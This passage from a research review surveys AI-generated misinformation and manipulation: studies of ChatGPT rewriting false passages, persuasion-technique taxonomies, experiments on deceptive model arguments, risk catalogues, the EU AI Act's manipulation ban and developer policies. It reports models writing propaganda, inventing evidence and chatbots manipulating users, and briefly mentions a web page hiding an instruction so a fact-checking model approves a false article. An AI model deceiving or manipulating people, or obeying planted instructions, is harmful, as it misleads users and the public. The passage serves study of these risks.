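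ChatGPT complied far more often when the request supplied a passage to work from. Chen and Shu sent ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 100 requests of each kind. It complied with only 5% of plain requests for misinformation, and with 9% when the request named a topic and a type. But it never refused to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a false passage, so the filter seller could have pasted in his own false story and had ChatGPT polish it. Those requests didn't mention misinformation, which may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, since ChatGPT also complied with 87% of requests to turn a true passage into "misinformation".

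Chen and Shu then tested whether people could spot the false text. Ten online workers marked news items as factual or not, going only by their own impression. On average, they caught 40.7% of the false items that people had written, but only 9.6% of the hallucinated news, where the errors were in details such as dates, names and quotations.

That comparison exaggerates the difference because the two sets of stories covered different subjects. The human-written ones came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so somebody had already found them suspicious. A fairer comparison uses stories from the same collection that ChatGPT had reworked. People caught 38.4% of the stories it had only paraphrased, almost as many as before the paraphrasing. They caught 24.2% of the stories it had rewritten to be more convincing, in a style that was "serious, calm and informative".

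The score also counts only how many false items people rejected. Someone who believed nothing would score 100%, so the score doesn't measure how well people can tell true from false. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and ten people are a small sample. The experiment is mainly useful as early evidence that a calmer style can make the same falsehood harder to notice.

Error categories are specific enough to serve as instructions for producing misinformation. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues adapted Chen and Shu's categories to build a dataset of over ten million texts. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced part of a fact with something false, added dates so that the false version looked like a recent change, or changed the description of a person or thing so that a familiar name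 seemed to mean something else. A language model then wrote each version in six styles, including a news report and a blog post.

Other models judged whether each passage was misinformation, and they caught the falsely dated claims most often. For claims about a single fact, GPT-4o caught about 99% of the falsely dated claims and about 90% of the plain factual errors. A small Llama 3 model caught about a third of the falsely dated claims and under a fifth of the factual errors. These categories work well for such tests because each one describes how a text departs from the facts, but they don't cover how the text affects its reader.

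### How a model is involved

In their July 2026 survey of misinformation research, Wei and colleagues classify cases by the language model's role. The model is an attacker when someone misuses it to produce or spread misinformation, a defender when it helps detect or correct misinformation, and a victim when someone fools it while it is checking claims.

They combine these roles with four layers at which an attack or a defence can take place:

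- **Content** is the claim or article itself.
- **Social context** is what surrounds it online, such as comments, shares and the accounts that post them.
- **Evidence** is the material that someone would consult to check it.
- **Verification workflow** is the process of checking.

Suppose the filter seller has a model write his article about contamination, which attacks the content layer. He then has it write fifty fake comments from worried neighbours, which attacks the social context. Finally, he posts invented laboratory reports where an automated fact-checker is likely to find them, which attacks the evidence. If the fact-checker uses a language model that reads the reports and rates the article as true, the model is a victim. He could also hide an instruction in the web page telling the model to approve the article.

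This scheme can classify a whole campaign, which Chen and Shu's scheme would break into separate texts. A comment saying "My kids have had stomach aches all week" is a minor falsehood on its own, but fifty similar comments make a false story look like common knowledge.

Wei and colleagues built the scheme by sorting published studies, mostly from 2022 to June 2026, so it reflects what researchers have chosen to examine. They found comparatively little work on models as victims, though the amount has recently grown. The victim in their scheme is always a checking system, and there is no separate role for the resident who reads the article. They count writing for a particular audience and playing on its emotions as attacks on content, but they don't break these down into specific techniques.

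### Twenty-three persuasion techniques

Lists of techniques came out of research on propaganda, which can mislead people without stating anything false. In 2019 Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues compiled 18 techniques and marked where each one appeared in a collection of news articles. Later researchers expanded the list for SemEval, a series of competitions for programs that analyse language. In one of these, Piskorski (2023) and colleagues asked teams to identify 23 techniques in the paragraphs of news articles. It was a popular task: 181 teams registered and 41 submitted results. The techniques fall into six categories:

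| Category | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name-calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Flag-waving, appeal to authority, appeal to popularity, appeal to values, appeal to fear or prejudice |
| Distraction | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification, false dilemma, consequential oversimplification |
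| Call | Slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, vagueness, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

A later competition on Slavic languages used a taxonomy of 25 persuasion techniques, to which its organisers had added false equivalence and appeals to pity (*Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*).

People often disagree about where these techniques occur. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports annotator agreement for the original collection of 18 techniques, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on both the phrase and the technique was initially only 0.24 to 0.28. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after a third annotator helped consolidate the labels. A program trained on such labels therefore learns judgments reached through discussion, and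 another group of annotators might have reached different ones.

Jose and colleagues trained programs to recognise six of these techniques and used them to compare human propaganda with propaganda by three language models. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 the main points of 1,000 news articles and told them to write propaganda about each. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than human propagandists did. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as people did, while Llama 3.1 used name-calling only about a third as often. Because the researchers asked for propaganda, the results don't show how often these models use such techniques in ordinary answers.

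The researchers also had three experts check 200 articles from Llama 3.1. The experts agreed well on which articles were propaganda, with an agreement score of 0.83. They agreed less on whether a sentence exaggerated or cast doubt. The program's labels for doubt matched theirs so poorly that the researchers dropped doubt from the comparison.

Some of the program's mistakes came from text that merely resembled propaganda. It labelled "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, apparently because of the words "our state". It flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language. It also had trouble telling appeals to fear from factual reports about earthquakes.

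### Forty-eight strategies from fact-checked claims

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, collected 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages. GPT-4o noted up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, which produced about 28,000 different descriptions. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies.

They also sorted 37 of the strategies into 13 groups. Some groups come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of social influence, such as people's tendency to follow authority or the crowd. Others cover appeals to emotion and ways of hiding, distorting or fabricating information. The remaining 11 strategies, including false causality and straw man arguments, didn't fit any group.

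Guo and colleagues matched 20 of the 23 SemEval techniques to strategies on their own list, though seven of the matches are partial. They found no counterpart for appeals to hypocrisy, red herrings or conversation killers. Many of their strategies are also missing from the SemEval list. Some, such as cherry-picking, misleading statistics and leaving out context, degrade the evidence. Others, such as scientific jargon and very specific detail, make a claim look better supported than it is. The researchers attribute this difference to the source material. News articles can use propaganda techniques while being accurate, whereas fact-checkers had rated 76.3% of the claims in the study false and 4.3% true.

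The most common strategies were:

| Strategy | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 64.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 50.2% |
| Appeal to fear | 30.0% |
| False attribution | 23.7% |
| Cherry-picking | 20.4% |

These figures can't show that false claims appeal to emotion more than true ones do, because the collection contains so few true claims. The figure for fabrication is also surprisingly low, at 1.2%. Guo and colleagues suggest that misinformation distorts facts more often than it invents them, but a made-up fact can read exactly like a real one, so GPT-4o may have missed many fabrications.

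True claims can use these techniques too, so treating a technique as proof of falsehood can make people or programs too suspicious. Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering as 50 simulated Americans, rate how believable claims were from 1 to 7. When they told it only about the techniques, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims didn't fall. When they added a reminder that a technique shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true, the model distinguished true claims from false ones better than it had with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder.

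The benefit for people was smaller. In an experiment with 749 Americans, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider among people who received both the strategies and the reminder than among people with no briefing, a difference that could be chance. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap was 0.42 points wider. The briefed group's belief in true claims didn't fall.

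### Eight deceptive strategies and their effects

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, built their list from text written by language models. They started with 840 arguments that Claude models had written for an earlier Anthropic study, under instructions that allowed deception. They then used the same instructions to generate 840 more from each of three other model families, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for a total of 3,360 arguments on subjects such as self-driving cars and lab-grown meat.

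For each family's arguments, two people and three language models noted the main deceptive pattern in each one. No model examined arguments from its own family. This produced 79 candidate strategies. Five experts kept those that were both persuasive and deceptive, and merged them into eight:

| Strategy | Appeals to | What the message does |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Reasoning | Invents facts or selects data so that a claim looks objective |
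| Logical fallacies | Reasoning | Draws a conclusion that its premises don't support |
| Topic manipulation | Reasoning | Avoids the issue, for example by attacking the other side's motives |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Reasoning | Keeps the claim vague and demands that others disprove it |
| Emotional manipulation | Emotion | Uses feelings such as compassion or hope in place of reasons |
| Appeal to social norms | Emotion | Relies on what most people do or have always done |
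| Manipulative framing | Emotion | Chooses words and metaphors that favour one interpretation |
| Authority misuse | Credibility | Invents credentials or quotes experts out of context |

A strategy counted as deceptive only if it involved saying something false, concealing something or being evasive. These three categories come from Information Manipulation Theory, an account of deception in conversation.

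Yeo and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.76 for the original labels and 0.80 to 0.87 for decisions about which strategies to keep, merge and group. These are much higher than the first scores for the propaganda collection, but agreement was easier to reach because two labels counted as the same if the coders decided, after discussion, that they meant the same thing. The scores also show only that the experts agreed while building the list. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether other people could reliably sort new messages into the eight categories.

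They then tested the strategies on 602 people. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote short arguments that each used a single strategy. Each participant rated their agreement with ten claims from 1 to 7, and rated each claim again after reading an argument about it. Five of the arguments supported the participant's view and five opposed it. A comparison group read purely factual arguments, and another group read arguments that combined three strategies.

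The researchers scored each response by how far the person moved in the direction of the argument:

$$\text{PSI} = S \cdot D \times (A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{pre}})$$

$A_{\text{pre}}$ and $A_{\text{post}}$ are the person's ratings before and after reading. $S$ is 1 if the person initially favoured the claim and −1 if they opposed it. $D$ is 1 if the argument took the person's side and −1 if it took the other side. Suppose someone rates a ban on petrol cars at 3, reads an argument for the ban, and then rates it at 5. Both $S$ and $D$ are −1, so the score is +2.

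Information manipulation worked best. It moved people who disagreed with it toward its position 69.7% of the time, compared with 57.3% for uncertainty exploitation, 39.7% for authority misuse and 39.0% for topic manipulation. Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opposing views significantly more than the factual arguments did. Combining emotional manipulation, information manipulation and framing worked no better than the strongest strategy alone.

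All four strategies succeeded less often when they supported what people already thought, with information manipulation succeeding 35.2% of the time. Part of this gap probably comes from the scale, because someone who already agrees at 6 can move up by only one point.

People were harder to sway if they knew more about the topic or did well on a test of whether they question intuitive answers. Trust in AI made no clear difference. The most common reason people gave for changing their minds was that the answer felt like logical reasoning. The researchers also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One said a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still thought the situation it described was possible.

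It is debatable how much of this shows a failure of reasoning. One invented claim was that, according to the World Health Organization, 15% of imported medicines are counterfeit or substandard. If true, that would be a good reason to worry about importing medicines, so someone who believed it and changed their mind may have reasoned well from false evidence. Uncertainty exploitation more clearly relies on bad reasoning, since nobody should accept a claim just because they can't disprove it.

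The ranking of strategies is also tentative. The experiment tested each strategy with only 20 arguments, all from one Claude model, so a strategy's success may partly reflect how well the model happened to write them. The researchers chose topics on which many people had no firm opinion and measured participants' views immediately after they read the arguments. They suggest that appeals to emotion and credibility might work better in a long conversation, which this experiment didn't include.

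### What a system does over a conversation

A label for a single message can't record that a chatbot remembered something its user said an hour earlier. El-Sayed and colleagues list mechanisms that cover the behaviour of the whole system, and they rank them by how likely each is to undermine people's reasoning:

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, false expertise | Higher |
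| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, making people doubt their own sense of reality | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Speaking as "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user's emotions, agreeing too readily | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, cherry-picking, an opening figure that influences later judgements | Intermediate |
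| Personalisation | Remembering details about the user, adapting to their personality | Lower |

Personalisation is at the bottom because adapting a good argument to someone's interests doesn't undermine their judgement. A chatbot that recommends trains might mention speed to one traveller and carbon emissions to another. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, for instance by identifying anxious users, on whom fearmongering is likely to work.

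El-Sayed and colleagues compiled the list from a literature review and workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics and economics. They kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly linked to persuasion. Much of that research is about people, robots or older computer programs, so it doesn't show how strongly each mechanism works in a language model. Because they didn't build the list by labelling text, it has no agreement score like those for the propaganda collection. They call the list a starting point and the ranking "not an exact science". Akbulut and colleagues later chose eight manipulative cues that they could count in a model's replies.

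### The tap-water claim under each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the same messages to show how the schemes differ. It includes the invented boil-water notice, the fake article with its made-up toxicologist, and the shop chatbot, which makes a false claim about hidden test results and constantly mentions the resident's baby. It also includes two versions of the message about lead, the seller's original and one that adds the missing fact but keeps the frightening tone. Some of the entries are debatable.

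| Scheme | Invented notice | Fake article | Shop chatbot | Lead message | Corrected lead message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Shu | Hallucination, total fabrication | Fake news, total fabrication | Misleading claim, unsubstantiated content | Cherry-picking, incomplete fact | None |
| Wei and colleagues | None | Attack on content | Attack on content | Attack on content | None |
| SemEval-2023 | None | Appeal to authority | Casting doubt, appeal to fear, repetition | Appeal to fear | Appeal to fear |
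| Guo and colleagues | Unverified claim | Fabrication, false attribution | Unverified claim, appeal to fear, repetition | Appeal to fear, lack of context | Appeal to fear |
| Yeo and colleagues | None | Information manipulation, authority misuse | Information manipulation, emotional manipulation | Information manipulation, emotional manipulation | Emotional manipulation, if it is still deceptive |
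| El-Sayed and colleagues | False authority | False authority, unmarked synthetic text | Fearmongering, personalisation | Fearmongering, cherry-picking | Stimulating negative emotions |

The invented notice is easy to classify by content but hard to classify by technique, because it states something false in a calm tone. Someone using Guo and colleagues' list might label it an appeal to authority because it mentions the town, but a genuine notice would get the same label. El-Sayed and colleagues' category of false authority fits because it includes a model's tendency to state false things confidently. The difficulty matters because Chen and Shu's readers were worst at spotting hallucinated news. A program that looks for emotional or exaggerated language could therefore miss the same falsehoods that people miss.

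A practical drawback of content labels is that someone has to check the facts before applying them. Nobody can call the notice a fabrication without first finding out that the town never issued it. An appeal to fear can be recognized as soon as the message appears, which is why Guo and colleagues hope that identifying such strategies will help with claims too new to have been checked.

Chen and Shu's scheme covers the original lead message, since its categories include cherry-picking and incomplete facts. Once the seller adds the missing fact, the scheme no longer applies, even if the message still manipulates a parent through fear. The technique lists would still label the message an appeal to fear. They would also give that label to a health department's warning about a street where the lead really was dangerous. The label shows where to look for manipulation, but someone still has to judge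 whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger.

Only El-Sayed and colleagues' list covers how the shop chatbot used what the resident told it. With the other lists, an analyst could label each message an appeal to fear but could not record that the chatbot had adapted it to her.

*ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects disinformation using the text itself and 17 labels. The labels cover the six SemEval technique categories, five emotions, and six kinds of role that a story can give its characters, such as aggressor or sufferer. Four language models supply the labels for training, and the program treats a label as less certain when they disagree. Across five datasets it scored 0.846, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.826 for the best competing system, though a competitor did better on news articles alone. The program uses only the wording of each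 item, so it cannot distinguish a real boil-water notice from an invented one with identical wording, which would require someone to check with the town.

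## How laws, developers and risk catalogues classify it

Researchers label false text and persuasion techniques to study them, but in risk catalogues, laws and company rules, the category often determines who has to deal with the problem. If a hallucinated boil-water notice counts as an error, the developer should make the model more accurate. If a commissioned article counts as misuse, someone has to find the user who ordered it. A chatbot that frightens its own user may be nobody's responsibility if it fits neither category.

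### Four risk catalogues

In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, an early catalogue of 21 risks in six areas. The catalogue divides misinformation and manipulation among three of those areas. Misinformation harms include falsehoods that a model produces without anyone meaning harm. Malicious uses include cheaper disinformation, more targeted manipulation and scams. Chatbots that exploit their users' trust come under human-computer interaction harms.

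*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal and colleagues, covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out chatbot errors that nobody intended. The researchers examined about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and separated people's tactics from their goals. Tactics include running fake accounts, falsifying evidence and tailoring messages to individuals. The most common goal, in about 27% of cases, was to manipulate public opinion. The filter seller's fake article would probably count as falsification for profit, but a political campaign could publish the same article to manipulate opinion. The 27% figure depends on which incidents journalists and others noticed.

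The MIT AI Risk Repository combines dozens of earlier catalogues. Its domains build on Weidinger and colleagues' work and separate misinformation, malicious use and human-computer interaction. It adds dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and manipulation, under AI system safety. A separate set of labels records whether a person or an AI system caused a harm, and whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal. These labels suit the case of the model trained on votes that invented a claim about a hospital, since nobody on the campaign asked for the claim. But whoever applies the second label must still decide whether misleading voters was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

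The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, although some of the evidence it discusses is about sycophancy and products built to hold attention, which may involve no malicious user.

| Catalogue | Model's own error | Influence operation | Chatbot manipulating its user |
|---|---|---|---|
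| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation harms | Malicious uses | Human-computer interaction harms |
| Marchal and colleagues | Not covered | Opinion manipulation | Only if someone misuses the chatbot |
| MIT repository | Misinformation | Malicious actors | Human-computer interaction or AI system safety |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Malicious use or risks to human autonomy |

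None of the four has a single category for all misinformation and manipulation. They mostly cover the two together when a person uses the model to mislead others. A company that based its tests on the misinformation entries would therefore check for factual errors and could miss a frightening message that contains only true statements.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans a few AI practices outright, starting with harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how the Commission reads the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Article 5(1)(a) applies if all of these conditions hold:

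1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

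A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats that link as a fifth condition and describes the overall threshold as high. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

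**Technique.** Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice, which have little to do with ordinary text. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. They needn't be hidden, since the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. An open guilt trip could therefore count as manipulative, as it does in Klenk's account.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The simulated booking assistant that learned to talk users out of their trips could be such a system. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

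Deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. This definition alone could cover many hallucinations, but the Commission says that a system that hallucinates incidentally "may not be considered to deploy deceptive techniques", particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

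The Future of Privacy Forum describes this exception as if a warning were enough, but the exception requires more. In the case of the invented boil-water notice, a general chatbot with a warning and reasonable safeguards could probably rely on the exception, but a chatbot that a water company set up to answer health questions would have a weaker case.

The Commission borrows from consumer law to interpret distorted behaviour and impaired decisions. A regulator has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average person's decision, and doesn't have to prove that it changed anyone's. If a system tailors its messages closely, the regulator can consider the likely effect on the particular person instead. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behaviour.

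True statements can still fall under the ban. The Commission cites the Court of Justice's view that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The seller's original message about lead fits that description well because it omits that the inspectors found only a trace.

In 2023 Franklin and colleagues criticised a draft of the ban for protecting behaviour but not preferences. They argued that a system could change what people want now and so change what they do much later. The final version still applies only if the person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The Commission partly answers the criticism by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and by accepting that the harm may take time to appear.

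**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act sets no minimum, so regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging self-harm clearly qualifies, but a few bruises normally don't. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers this lawful under Article 5 because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term benefits outweigh it.

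Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also does not require proof that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

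Article 5(1)(b) covers only a short list of vulnerabilities. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it. Being an anxious parent probably doesn't count either, for the same reason, so the shop chatbot that keeps mentioning a resident's baby would have to come under Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) would fit better if the seller instead aimed the chatbot at elderly people with failing memories and used it to persuade them to hand over their savings.

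### Whether the law catches a commissioned false article

Suppose the filter seller publishes his commissioned article in the EU. Because he uses the model for his business, he is a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority and not for purely personal purposes.

It is harder to say whether the AI system deploys a deceptive technique when it only writes the text and the seller publishes it. The Commission says the ban may cover "deceptive AI-generated content" that presents false information and distorts behaviour, so it could cover the seller's article. Readers who buy filters because of the article would be making decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made.

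The case is most likely to fail on the harm requirement, because the price of an unnecessary filter is hardly a significant financial loss for most households. The case against the seller would be much stronger if the article led thousands of people to spend heavily, or told parents to add a dangerous chemical to their children's water. The false claim could be worded identically in all three situations, with only the price or the accompanying advice different.

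Model providers also have duties. The Commission expects them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse, such as building in safeguards and excluding banned uses in their terms. A provider doesn't necessarily break the law when someone uses its model to write a false article.

Article 50 of the Act is more likely to apply to the seller. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Public health and consumer safety both count. Calling the article an advertisement wouldn't necessarily exempt the seller, because the Commission's exemption for advertising text doesn't cover claims about health or consumer safety.

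Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to examine the substance and at least check the facts. The person responsible should also be publicly identifiable. A seller who knows his story is false and hides behind an imitation newspaper would struggle to meet these conditions.

He could comply with this rule by clearly labelling the article as AI-generated. The label might make readers more careful, but he wouldn't have to correct the story. If he wrote the same lies by hand, Article 50 wouldn't apply. The Commission stresses that meeting the transparency rules doesn't make a system or its output lawful in other respects.

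The duty to label also depends on who publishes the text. A resident who generates a similar article in her spare time, with no business interest, generally has no duty to label it. If the seller hires an advertising agency and doesn't control whether or how it uses AI, the agency, rather than the seller, is the deployer. When the seller's shop chatbot repeats the claim in a private conversation, it isn't publishing text to the public. The relevant duty then falls on the chatbot's provider, who must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

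Consumer law is probably the simplest way to stop him. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, whether or not they use AI, and the Commission points out that it doesn't require the harm to be significant. The directive wouldn't cover a political activist who published the same story but wasn't selling anything.

### What is in force in December 2026

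The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its rules, but not the ban on manipulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary of the changes, and Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Latvia's central bank, give these dates:

| Rule | Date it applies from |
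|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Telling people about chatbots and labelling public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
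| Duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

New bans also took effect on 2 December 2026, but they cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not misinformation. The Act's delayed high-risk rules are more relevant because they cover systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A campaign's vote-trained model could therefore have to meet extra requirements, but not until the end of 2027.

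### The Code of Practice

The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to developers such as OpenAI and Google. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help them comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

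The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Unlike Article 5, this description covers changes in belief that don't lead to any decision. It also includes persuasion without requiring it to be misleading. But it covers only influence that is large in scale or aimed at such decision-makers, so a model that could only help one seller mislead one town wouldn't meet it.

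Article 5 prohibits a practice, whereas the Code requires developers that follow it to assess the risk, decide how much is acceptable and put protections in place. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties in the Act that underlie the Code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the Code, which limits how far they can disregard manipulation in their own safety policies.

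### What developers track and forbid

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind has reported tests of Gemini 3 Pro, using methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe.

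OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

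Testing a model before release may reveal little about the damage a false article can do, because that damage depends on who publishes, shares and believes it. But investigators can act only after someone has started misusing the model, and they can't monitor people who run it on their own computers. OpenAI released models that can be run this way in August 2025.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its Claude models to create misinformation or conduct influence operations. The version that took effect in September 2025 relaxed a broad restriction on political campaign content to focus on deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. The policy now restricts content based more on its intended use than on whether it is political.

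A usage policy can be much stricter than the law because a company doesn't have to prove harm to close an account. The filter seller would break Anthropic's rules by asking for the false article, even if nobody ever read it. But these rules govern customers, so no one has broken them if a model misleads its user without being asked to, and the developer has to find the problem through testing.

### Defining manipulation by its outcome or its process

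According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI Act and the Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires both a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm. It therefore doesn't apply to a system that gives someone honest reasons for a choice that turns out badly, or to one that tricks someone harmlessly.

The case for requiring harm is strongest when the penalty is severe. Advertisers, campaigners and charities appeal to emotion, and a regulator who could fine them for the technique alone would have great power over ordinary speech. If the law requires harm, the regulator has grounds to act without settling what counts as a fair appeal to fear. The requirement also directs attention to the cases that matter most to the people affected.

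El-Sayed and colleagues argue for focusing on the process of manipulation rather than its outcomes. They think people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad. Outcomes also have many causes, so they are hard to trace to a conversation, whereas a developer can change how a model argues. El-Sayed and colleagues believe companies have mostly neglected this approach and instead written rules against particular outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm.

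Research ethics is another reason to study the process. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't deliberately cause real harm to participants. This means nobody can directly test, before a model's release, whether it manipulates people into significant harm. Small harms could also add up across society even if no individual loses much, as when an article costs each of ten thousand households the price of a filter.

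Defenders of the legal approach can argue that Article 5 lets regulators act before harm occurs, because the harm only has to be reasonably likely. The Commission also considers how many people are affected when it judges how serious the harm is. This argument is less convincing for small losses, because the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be significant.

El-Sayed and colleagues expect that reducing manipulation would prevent many bad outcomes, because people make worse choices when a system exploits their biases. But when Akbulut and colleagues counted a model's manipulative cues, the count didn't consistently predict whether the model changed people's minds. A developer could therefore remove many of these cues without making the model much less influential. People who define manipulation by its process can reply that it wrongs people even when it fails, but that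 is a poor basis for a €35 million fine.

Article 5 allows the hidden influence of the Commission's stop-smoking chatbot because quitting is good for smokers. El-Sayed and colleagues would still count that influence as a wrong, though they accept that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh it. A developer could avoid the conflict by having the chatbot tell smokers how it influences them and ask for their consent.

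## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Laws and company policies on manipulation mostly concern influence that succeeds, and it isn't obvious that false claims persuade as well as true ones. True conclusions usually have more evidence behind them, and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. But a model that is free to invent evidence can always produce something that sounds convincing.

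Some experiments compare a model arguing for a false conclusion with a model arguing for a true one. Others examine the individual claims a model makes to support a conclusion, which can be false even when the conclusion is reasonable, or true when it isn't.

### Single messages

The early experiments used short pieces of text by GPT-3. In 2023 Giovanni Spitale and colleagues showed about 700 people true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, some written by GPT-3 and others by real Twitter users. People were slightly less likely to spot a false tweet if GPT-3 had written it, but also more likely to recognise a true one. GPT-3's clear writing seems to have made both its true and false tweets more believable.

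Spitale and colleagues asked people to judge the tweets but didn't measure whether the tweets changed anyone's mind. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* treats whether messages change minds as a separate question.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) measured whether people agreed with propaganda after reading it. They had GPT-3 write new versions of six articles from covert Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. Among Americans who read no article, 24% agreed with the main claims, compared with 47% among people who read the original propaganda and 44% among people who read GPT-3's versions. When a person improved the prompt or threw out the weakest articles, GPT-3's versions were about as persuasive as the originals. The experiment showed that machine-written propaganda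 could change opinions, but it included no truthful articles, so it didn't test whether true claims would have persuaded more people.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants.

### Why conversation works better

A chatbot can answer objections as people raise them, while the writer of a fixed message has to guess them in advance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much this helps, along with several other things that might make a model persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they tested 19 models on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again.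 The effect is the difference, in points, between their final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

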